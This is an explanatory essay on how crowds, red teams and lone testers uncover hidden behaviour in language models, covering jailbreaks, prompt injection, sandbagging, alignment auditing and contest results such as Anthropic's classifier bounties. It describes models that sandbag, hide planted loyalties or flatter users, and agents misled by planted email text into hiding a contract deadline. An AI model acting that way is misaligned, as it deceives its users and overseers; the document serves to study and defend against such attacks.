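# Groups and Lone Testers in Uncovering Hidden Behaviour of AI Models

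## What is hidden model behaviour, and who tries to bring it out?

A language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly operates other software, in response to input. Its developers train it on large amounts of data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test it. Tests can cover only a small fraction of the inputs a model could meet, so it may have abilities or tendencies that neither ordinary use nor routine testing shows. These are its hidden behaviour. Company staff, government institutes, academics, hobbyists and criminals all look for it, with very different amounts of time and help.

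### Three kinds of hidden behaviour

The most familiar kind of hidden behaviour is help that safeguards block. A user who asks a commercial chatbot how to build a bomb gets a refusal, but the relevant knowledge may still be in the model. The *safeguards* are training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use the service. A single refusal doesn't show that the model will refuse the same request every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 100 times each in their original wording. For half of the requests, an automated judge with a fairly strict rubric counted at least one answer as harmful.

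A model can also have a skill that nobody has yet drawn out. For example, a model may guess wrong when a tester pastes a program into a chat window and asks for the security flaw in it, but find the flaw if it can run the program, read the error messages and try fifty times. The model is the same in both tests, and no safeguard blocked it in the first.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do or tends to do. The methods for eliciting skills are fairly standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies' testing practices, lists several: more computing time per answer, better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged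 Capabilities* (2026) points out that tests that only prompt a model give a lower bound on its capability. The true level may be higher by an unknown amount.

Training can also instil hidden objectives and habits. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering its users, promoting itself or holding a secret loyalty to a particular country. They trained most of the models not to admit to the behaviour, and these seldom do when questioned. Flattery turns up in many ordinary replies, but a secret loyalty may show only in particular contexts, so a tester who never raises the right subject will miss it. An unwanted objective can also arise by accident, when training rewards something slightly different from what the developer intended. *Alignment auditing* is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour of this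 sort.

The categories overlap in *sandbagging*, where a model conceals its true capabilities during a test, so that an instilled habit hides a real skill. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, imitated this with models that perform badly unless a password appears in the input. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task reliably recovered the lost performance, but clever prompting did not.

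### Attacks, red teams and evaluations

A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks are narrow, with wording that works for one request on one model but fails on another. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. It is far more useful to an attacker, who can find or buy it once and then ask for almost anything.

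The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a *prompt injection*. Someone plants text in an email, a web page or a code file, and an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) reads it while doing a job for its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Many researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" alone to cover attacks typed straight into a chat as well.

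*Red teaming* is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The practice passed through Cold War simulations into computer security and then AI, and the term lost some precision along the way. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and finds no agreement on scope, structure or criteria. The red teams were of three types: hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, and language models set to attack other models (or themselves).

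OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that people bring variety to red teaming and automated methods bring scale, but that automated attackers at the time often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. Current practice combines the two, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which adds that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities that exist. When a red team finds nothing, the model may be robust or the team may have missed its vulnerabilities.

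A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, usually to judge how dangerous it could be. A red team can get past a model's safeguards without establishing this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming exercises typically end as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether the content would help anyone more than an ordinary web search. Capability evaluations strongly influence release decisions. Developers use them to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be and to support *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. If an evaluation underestimates the model, a safety case based on it will contain the same error. The European Union's code of practice for AI therefore requires its signatories to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. This standard is hard to meet if the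 misuser is a well-funded organisation and the evaluator is a small team with a few weeks.

### What an attack success rate counts

Studies usually sum up attacks in an *attack success rate*, and the phrase has two meanings that can differ enormously.

The share of attempts that succeed and the share of test scenarios broken are different measures, and one can't replace the other. For example, testers might make 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios, each with one forbidden action that an attacker wants from the model. If exactly one attempt succeeds in each scenario, the success rate per attempt is 1% (10 of 1,000), but the testers have broken 100% of the scenarios. If all ten successes fall in the same scenario, the rate per attempt is still 1%, but the share of scenarios broken is only 10%.

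Real results show the same spread. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against the least robust model, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, including at least one in every scenario.

Researchers define attack success rate differently. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define it as a share of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the word "attack" is misleading because published rates generally give the share of attack *goals* met. That share means little without the number of attempts per goal. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues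 found a published comparison that ignored this. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first counted a goal as met if the best of 392 responses passed, while the second had only one response per goal.

The rate per attempt matters for an attacker who can send only one poisoned email, while the share of scenarios broken matters for one who can try a thousand times and needs a single success. The choice of rate also affects any comparison of groups with individuals, because a larger group makes more attempts and will tend to break more scenarios even if its members never communicate.

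### From the lone tester to the organised adversary

Testers and attackers fall roughly on a ladder, and the rungs differ in what people (or programs) share with each other.

A *lone tester* is one person or AI agent working without anyone else's results. What they find depends on their skill, the hours they put in and their habits.

A *pooled crowd* consists of many testers who work separately and whose findings an organiser counts together. They make more attempts, and more varied ones, than a lone tester would. But they don't cooperate, so if two of them each have half of a working method, nobody puts the halves together.

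In a *communicating group*, testers see each other's findings as they work and build on them. A stranger can complete a method that another tester has only partly worked out, and nobody needs to repeat an approach that someone else has already shown to fail.

*Coordinated agents* are several AI agents that divide a task or share results. They can do what a communicating group does, but at machine speed, at any hour, and in whatever numbers the computing budget allows. It is less clear whether they also bring variety, since copies of one model may well share its blind spots.

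An *organised adversary* is a group with a common aim, a budget, time and a division of labour, such as a criminal enterprise or an intelligence service. It can hire specialists, spend months on one target, and use every kind of tester lower on the ladder, including coordinated agents. It also has good reason to keep a discovery secret until it is useful. The ladder is ordered by resources and cooperation, which do not guarantee results, and one gifted lone tester may well outdo a large, careless crowd.

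Entrants in public contests compete with one another, so these contests are less collective than their hundreds or thousands of participants suggest. The contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had several public leaderboards and a $171,800 prize pool that rewarded, among other things, speed and being the first to break a target. Under those rules, an entrant who shares a good method early gives up prize money. Contest entrants are therefore usually a pooled crowd, working separately. They are not fully independent, because they start with the same published techniques, but the results show signs of separate work. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of the five, a single entrant had contributed every attack.

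Feffer and colleagues also noted that crowds under time pressure concentrate on areas where harmful output is easy to get and may leave harder ones untouched. Majumdar and colleagues hold that red teaming is fundamentally a team exercise, in which engineers, policy experts and specialists in the field where a system is used question it together. By that standard, a prize contest is not red teaming, however many people enter.

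### Knowing a find from a false alarm

A tester can usually tell when a jailbreak has worked, because the evidence is on the screen. With agents, a program can often check for success. Dziemian and colleagues compared the agent's actions with the scenario's forbidden action, and in most scenarios a second automated judge then read the agent's reply for signs that it had revealed the attack.

Text answers are harder for software to judge than for people. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators over the same 1,040 responses. All eight agreed on 928, but 918 of those were unanimous verdicts of failure. Of the 48 responses that a human annotator counted as successes, 39 were among the 112 on which the evaluators split. The problem was starker for an attack studied by Nguyen and colleagues, which translated requests into less common languages. It succeeded on 96% of requests if any answer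 without a refusal phrase counted, and on 2.7% under the stricter rubric. In one batch of 50 responses, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which any reader would notice at once. So the claim that jailbreaks are easy to recognise holds best for a careful reader, and even that reader needs some expertise, since the annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

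A suspected hidden objective offers no such moment. One flattering reply doesn't prove that a model has one, since many models flatter. The auditor has to show a pattern and rule out innocent explanations, and this goes wrong even under good conditions. In a game that Taylor and colleagues organised, a team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three of the others. The opposing side had given the models odd quirks to cause this confusion, so the error rate is probably higher than it would be with an honest developer's model. In experiments like these, the organisers can check the auditor's conclusions because they know the right answer. In *AuditBench*, for example, an automated investigator submits ten guesses, and a classifier compares them with the behaviour that Sheshadri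 and colleagues planted. Auditors of a model in real use have no known answer to check against.

This difference affects what a group can gain. More people will produce more possible jailbreaks and more suspicions about a model's objectives. Telling real jailbreaks from failed ones takes little effort, so most of the extra candidates add little work. But each extra suspicion about a model's objectives may take days of work to confirm or rule out.

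## Why might a group find what one person misses?

Fifty people testing a model usually find more than one person does, most obviously because they make more attempts. Variety among the testers and communication between them may also help, but all three factors usually occur together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another. Extra attempts bring diminishing returns, and communication sometimes makes a group perform worse.

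### More attempts

Suppose that a tester has probability p of breaking a certain target, for example of getting a model to answer one forbidden request. The tester fails with probability 1 − p. If n testers work independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each tester independently has a 10% chance of finding a behaviour, the chance that at least one finds it is 65% with ten testers and more than 99% with fifty. One person who makes the same number of independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, is just as likely to find it, so this part of a group's advantage doesn't depend on having more people.

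Independence means that, for a target with a known p, one tester's failure does not change the next tester's chance of success. This is a strong assumption, and it fails if the testers learned their methods from the same website, if they copy each other, or if the developer notices the first attempts and tightens the safeguards.

The formula also requires the right p for each target, and an average over many targets is a poor substitute. For example, if 40% of targets are fairly easy (p = 0.10 for each tester) and 60% are hard (p = 0.005), the average is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.043. The correct method is to apply the formula to the easy and hard targets separately and then combine the results, rather than put 0.043 straight into the formula.

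| Testers | Easy targets broken | Hard targets broken | All targets broken | Shortcut using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 5% | 29% | 36% |
| 50 | 99% | 22% | 53% | 89% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 63% | 78% | almost 100% |

Fifty testers should break about 53% of the targets, compared with the 89% the shortcut predicts. The gap arises because about 93% of all successes fall on the easy targets. The testers succeed five times on average on each easy target, and four of those successes add nothing to the share of targets broken. The hard targets average only one success for every four targets, so most of them remain unbroken.

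The shape of the formula has the same effect. Raising p from 0.043 to 0.10 lifts the chance that fifty testers break a target from 89% to 99%, but lowering p to 0.005 cuts it to 22%. The curve is concave, so uneven values of p give a lower average result than even values with the same mean (Jensen's inequality). In this example, it would take about 340 testers to reach the 89% that the shortcut predicts for fifty, so extrapolating from a small sample's average can badly underestimate the number of testers needed.

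### Variety and overlap

Differences between testers have the opposite effect. Two testers who each have a 50% chance of breaking a target will together break it 75% of the time. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but together they break the target 91% of the time. For a given average, the chance that all the testers fail is highest when they are equally good.

This effect is small on hard targets if testers differ only in their level of skill. Fifty testers who each have a 0.5% chance of breaking a hard target will together break it 22% of the time. If one specialist has a 25% chance and the other 49 have none, the average is the same and the group's chance rises only to 25%. Variety helps more when testers are good at different targets. Another tester with common skills will mostly break easy targets that others have already broken, while one with an unusual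 skill may break targets that nobody else could.

Overlap between testers reduces the benefit of variety. In an extreme case, the fifty testers fall into five clusters of ten, and the members of each cluster try the same thing and succeed or fail together. The fifty then do no better than five independent testers, and the share of all targets they break drops from 53% to 18%. Real crowds are somewhere between this case and full independence, but few published exercises give enough detail to say where.

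Organisers can cause overlap, since everyone in an exercise usually reads the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the expertise required, and whether they defined harm or gave examples of it. Some were simply to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk area and listed its subcategories.

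The team then ran a simulation in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions, written for human testers at Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version, and the team sent every attack to five open models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model judged the answers. After technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

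Attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. But the effect of detail varied by kind of harm. For autonomy, more detail lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3%, while for psychological harm the most detailed instructions had the highest rate, at 22.7%. Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm explicitly succeeded less often than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%), and medium-length instructions succeeded less often than both short and long ones.

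Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31, so the kind of harm mattered nearly as much as the model. The findings held when the team used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

The evidence is weaker for the effects of examples and definitions than for those of the kind of harm and the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues set deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else in those texts may explain part of their effect. The study had no human participants, and it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many duplicated each other or what all 45 versions found together, so it bears only indirectly on overlap. If one sheet of instructions can raise or lower the success of every attack written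 from it, testers who read the same sheet are not independent, and recruiting more of them won't reveal the harms it steers them away from. An easy remedy would be to give testers different instructions.

Shared materials are another likely source of overlap. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or use collections of test prompts. Some had written their collections from scratch, but others had adapted existing ones. Two teams that adapt the same collection will repeat some of each other's tests without ever meeting. Most of these collections are in English and come from institutions in richer countries, so a hundred teams could all miss how a model behaves in other languages.

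There is only weak evidence that seeking variety by recruiting testers with different backgrounds produces more successful attacks. In *STAR* (2024), testers tried to make a chatbot break rules on hate speech and stereotypes about particular groups. Testers who belonged to the targeted group got it to break one of the rules 41% of the time, compared with 35% for outsiders, a gap that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.10). Outsiders did slightly better at breaking the specific rule they were assigned to attack, but chance could explain that difference too.

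Background mattered more when people judged the results. Raters from the targeted group considered 50% of the hate speech dialogues to be violations, compared with 40% for other raters, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A varied group may therefore recognise problems that a uniform one would dismiss, even if it doesn't provoke more of them.

Software can also suggest perspectives that a tester lacks. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites attacks from the viewpoint of different invented people. Eleven industry practitioners worked first with their own strategies, then with suggestions drawn from a list of risk categories, and finally with the tool. A study of that size can show whether professionals find such a tool useful, but not how many more targets a crowd would break with it.

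### Real groups against pooled individuals

Communication lets testers combine partial ideas, which neither numbers nor variety alone can do. For example, a jailbreak might have two parts and work only when someone has both. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of thinking of each part, independently of the other. One tester then has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of thinking of both. If fifty testers work separately, the chance that at least one thinks of both is about 12%. If they share everything, the chance rises to about 85%, because the two parts can come from different testers.

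The example assumes that sharing takes no time or effort and that the group always notices that the two parts fit, so real groups may do much worse. Psychologists have studied how groups compare with individuals since the 1950s, mostly through brainstorming, in which people suggest as many ideas as they can and hold back criticism. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised the method, claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

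Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim in 1958 with twelve groups of four men and 48 men who worked alone. They then randomly sorted the men who had worked alone into twelve "nominal groups" of four and pooled each group's ideas, counting repeated ideas once, to measure what four people produce without interacting. The nominal groups came up with nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones, almost the exact opposite of what Osborn had claimed.

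Most later experiments had the same result. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 comparisons, including the original. Nominal groups produced more ideas than real groups in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Nominal groups also always had higher total quality, which depends heavily on the number of ideas, but measures such as average quality showed no consistent pattern.

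Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause in four experiments. In the first, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess them personally, and others expected a single assessment of their group's combined output. If real groups produced fewer ideas only because members left the work to others, personal assessment should have closed the gap. It helped a little, but real groups still produced far fewer ideas, averaging 32 under personal assessment and 24 under collective assessment, compared with 84 and 65 for nominal groups. The researchers also rated more of the nominal groups' ideas as good (13 against 3 under personal assessment).

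The second and third experiments examined fear of judgement. Students who worked alone had fewer ideas when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them. If groups already suffered from this fear, adding outside judges should have hurt solitary workers more than groups, but it did not clearly do so. The third experiment was small, so this is only weak evidence against fear of judgement as the explanation.

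The fourth experiment found a much larger effect. Sixty students brainstormed about unemployment, some around a table and others in separate rooms with a set of lights that showed who was speaking. In two of the conditions with lights, students could talk only when nobody else was talking. Groups of four under this rule averaged 38 ideas if they could hear each other and 46 if they could not, while groups around a table averaged 56. When students had the same lights but could ignore them, the average was 103, almost the same as the 106 for people who simply worked alone. Waiting for a turn caused most of the loss of ideas, and whether people heard the others' ideas made no significant difference.

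Psychologists call this *production blocking*, and a later review, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, also treats it as a major cause of the loss. It should matter much less to people who test AI models, because each tester types into a separate window and can read a shared log at any time, so nobody has to wait. Consistent with this, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the earlier studies and found that groups lost more when members spoke their ideas aloud than when they wrote them down. Larger groups also lost more. Production blocking is more of a concern for a red team that gathers around one screen or spends its day in a video call.

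Brainstorming also differs from red teaming in that it rewards the number of suggestions, and nobody in the room can test them. Red teamers can test whether a jailbreak works, and they can share a partly working one for others to build on. *Crisis mapping*, in which volunteers turn reports from a disaster into a map, is closer to this cumulative work. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* compared teams of up to 32 people on this task with equal numbers of people working independently. Team members each put in less effort and drifted towards easier, less productive parts of the job. Even so, the largest teams did better than the same number of independent workers because they collaborated more. So the brainstorming result does not apply to every task, although people in groups are probably tempted to leave work to others whatever the task.

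Dividing the work may reduce that temptation. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Harkins and Petty (1982) in which people listed uses for an object. Those who thought each group member had a different object produced more ideas than those who thought everyone had the same one. A red team could copy this by assigning each tester a different risk area, which would also reduce overlap.

### Copying and combining

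A second line of research concerns how much the members of a group should see of each other's work. Researchers usually picture the group's problem as a landscape in which each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. A searcher who only moves uphill may get stuck on a low peak, because reaching a higher one requires going down first. In an *efficient* network, news of a good solution reaches everyone quickly, for instance because all members can see each other's work, while in an inefficient one it passes slowly from neighbour to neighbour.

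Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007), simulated searchers who imitate more successful ones. On complex problems, efficient networks did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the best early solution and stopped exploring others. Mason and Watts found the opposite with real people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In 256 web experiments, groups of 16 worked on a complex problem, and those in efficient networks did better.

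One explanation is that people copy differently from Lazer and Friedman's simulated searchers. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results in a single simulation by changing one rule. At each step, their 100 searchers looked at a few others, adopted a solution if it beat their own, and otherwise tried a small change. Inefficient networks did better when searchers considered the best solution they saw, while efficient networks did better when they considered the most common one. The second rule spreads solutions more slowly, which leaves the group more time to explore. It also seems closer to what Mason and Watts observed, since their participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts had.

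*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers a different explanation. In most earlier models, searchers could only copy, so a group could never find anything its members would have missed alone. In this model, each of 16 simulated searchers had a skill that revealed certain nearby solutions. A searcher could copy a neighbour's position, or stay put and ask what the neighbour's skill revealed from there. A sparse network did better when searchers only copied, while a fully connected one did better when they only collaborated.

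Both explanations are plausible, and they are compatible. But they come from simulations, which can show that a mechanism would produce the disagreement without showing that it did. Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation has slightly more direct support, from the copying habits of real participants. In the data science contests described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), groups of people with inefficient networks found better solutions than those with efficient ones in every trial, so a difference between people and computer models does not fully explain the disagreement. The task probably matters too, since *Learning along with others* (2013) reports a systematic link between the difficulty of a search and the network that suits it best.

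A group attacking a model should usually be judged by its best find, because one working jailbreak may be enough. Akçakır and colleagues measured a group's best result separately from its average. On complex problems, copying raised the average member's result but lowered the group's best result below that of searchers who shared nothing. Collaboration raised the best result above that level. If the same holds for jailbreaking, a forum could find more than its members would separately if they help each other develop different ideas, but less if they all drop their own ideas to repeat the latest half-working jailbreak.

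What people share may matter as much as how often they share it. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave networks of 16 people a complex problem and varied the connections between them. People in tightly clustered networks gathered more diverse information but proposed less diverse theories. For a red team, information includes which attempts failed and how the model responded, while theories are ideas about why the safeguards might fail. If the result applies to red teams, members could share their observations early and keep their theories to themselves for a while. Akçakır and colleagues suggest something similar for well-connected groups, which did well in their simulations when members collaborated first and copied later.

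### What a fair comparison must hold equal

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned red teamers to work alone or together with equal total effort. The argument that testers who communicate do better than testers who work separately and pool their results therefore rests on analogies with brainstorming, mapping and simulated search, and on cases in which several things differed at once.

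The closest study varied what testers were paid for. In a draft paper, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) recruited 521 people online for one experiment and 554 for another. Each participant held three conversations with a small open model and tried to make it produce harassing messages. The control group's bonus worked like an ordinary bounty and depended only on how harassing the replies were. The treatment group's bonus also depended on novelty, which software scored by comparing each message with earlier ones.

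Participants worked separately in both groups, so the novelty score was a weak substitute for communication. It could steer people away from familiar inputs but could not give them anything to build on. It made their inputs more varied, but the model's outputs did not consistently become more varied, and participants found it harder to provoke harassment. On average, total novelty-weighted harm was lower in the treatment group. That group produced more such harm per euro in the first experiment, where its bonus could at most equal the control group's, but not in the second, where its bonus was at least as high. So asking people to explore can make harmful outputs harder to provoke, without guaranteeing more varied ones.

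A trial of communication itself would need at least two baselines, because comparing a group with a single person mixes all three advantages together. With fifty hours of testing to allocate, the useful comparisons are these:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| One tester for one hour, against one tester for fifty hours | More attempts, plus what the tester learns along the way |
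| One tester for fifty hours, against fifty separate testers for one hour each | Variety, minus the benefit of one person's accumulated learning |
| Fifty separate testers, against fifty who see each other's work, for one hour each | Communication |

The last comparison is the one Taylor, Berry and Block made with their nominal groups. It is fair only if both sides use the same total effort, including the time group members spend reading and writing messages. Where software makes the attempts, both sides should also use the same number of queries and the same amount of computing. Fifty people can finish in an hour what would take one person more than a working week. That speed helps an attacker in a hurry, but it doesn't measure how much each hour of work achieves.

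Random assignment is also needed to make the people in groups comparable to those working alone. If skilled testers choose to join communities, the communities will look good whether or not their members help each other. Everyone should start with the same instructions, tools and knowledge of earlier jailbreaks. Pay should also be the same, because if a cooperative forum outperforms a prize contest, the incentives may explain the difference.

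The targets, the model version, its safeguards and the rule for counting a success must be identical. The organisers should count each distinct find once, however many people report it, and give the success rate both per attempt and per target.

Finally, members of a communicating group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation, whatever its size. The sixty students in Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment made only three groups per condition, which was enough to detect a twofold difference but would not have been enough to detect a small one. Comparing ten communicating groups of fifty with ten pooled crowds of the same size would require 1,000 testers. Groups of four would require only 80, but the losses in brainstorming grew with group size, so a result from groups of four might not hold for a crowd.

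## What do open contests and bounties find that one tester does not?

Contests and bounties provide most of the evidence on what large numbers of testers find, though they are not controlled trials. The most direct comparison available comes from one contest in which a crowd, a few individuals and an automated search tested the same targets.

### A crowd, three individuals and a search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's automated attacks, adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, ten models and five defences. In each challenge, contestants wrote a prompt injection for an agent with a simulated job, such as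 handling office messages or travel plans. The models appeared under made-up names, and contestants did not know whether a defence was in place.

Contestants and one of the automated attacks had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The automated attack was a search that used up to 800 queries per scenario, with one language model proposing variations on earlier attempts and another scoring the results.

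At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, so the crowd's score was 100%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75% of them, about seven scenarios fewer than the crowd and about two more than the search, which succeeded in 69%. The other two people did worse than the search.

Up to a few hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's runs varied a lot, and they expect that several independent runs would do much better. By the pooling formula, if every run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would break 90% of the scenarios and three would break 97%. These figures are too optimistic, because some scenarios are probably hard for every run. Still, much of the gap between the crowd and the search could come from the crowd's larger number of separate attempts.

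Nasr and colleagues also conclude that people needed fewer queries than the search. They counted a scenario as broken within a given number of queries if any contestant broke it within that number. This seems to leave out the queries of everyone who failed, so it reflects the fastest successful contestant more than the total number of queries a crowd uses.

The comparison between individuals is weaker still, because it covers only three people, who divided their effort unevenly between scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts at each scenario. Someone who tried only 20 scenarios may have been better than any of the three.

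The crowd broke everything, but most of its attempts failed. In the challenges with GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the challenge and settings. At rates that low, one person could easily give up before succeeding. An organiser who relied on the best of the three would have missed weaknesses in about seven scenarios that somebody else could exploit.

### Anthropic's invited and public tests

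Anthropic ran two large tests of its *constitutional classifiers*, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful material. They are named after the written list of rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to generate their training examples. Participants in both tests tried to find a universal jailbreak, but the results differed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an invited bounty programme against a prototype. Participants tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. When answers had to be about as detailed as that model's, no report contained more than five, and the best participant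 got six across all their reports.

A public test followed in February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal.

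| | Invited test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two months | One week |
| Testers | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one level, of 13,960 users |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours by the 339; over 10,000 by all users |
| Feedback | Verdicts on a submitted report, then usually one resubmission | Automated grading during the attempt |
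| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | Apparently about 0.4 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Main prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on questions answered | $10,000 for the first to pass all levels, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

The two crowds attacked different systems, so their results don't show that a bigger crowd found what a smaller one had missed. The prototype refused nearly half of ordinary requests, which made it harder to attack but also meant that Anthropic could not have used it in a product. The public test seems to have used an improved version that refused far less. The public testers also had faster feedback and fewer questions to answer, all in one field.

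The headcounts also measure different things. Participants in the invited test counted as active if they had made at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. The figure of 339 for the public test includes only people who had passed a level, and leaves out more than 13,000 others who together made over half of the chats.

Chance could also easily explain why one test produced one universal jailbreak and the other produced none. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady average rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour test would produce none about 28% of the time (e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28). If 10,000 hours is the better figure for the public test, that chance rises to about 62%.

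The invited test produced no universal jailbreak, but its participants together answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, which no single report did. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports, reasoning that a real attacker can use several jailbreaks. An organised adversary could also combine different people's jailbreaks and get at least a partial answer to every question.

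When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring reports, they found many answers that earned points from the automated grader but were much less useful than an unguarded model's would have been. They concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. People paid by score will look for weaknesses in the scoring as well as in the model.

Both tests also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One report in the invited test seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but Anthropic traced this to an error in the system's setup. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* noted that an interface bug early in the public test let some users advance through levels without a real jailbreak. Many people with different habits are more likely than one tester to stumble on a problem the organisers were not looking for, though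 one tester might have found either of these faults.

Further testing found more universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one against the original classifiers, apparently the one from the public test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later bounty round against a system of the same design. Participants made 695,000 queries and found four methods for getting answers to all eight target questions at half detail or better. So the lack of a universal jailbreak in the invited test was weak evidence that none existed for classifiers of this type.

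### How far one find carries

A discovery is more useful if it works on targets that its discoverer never tried. The prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in 2025 provides the best data on this. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

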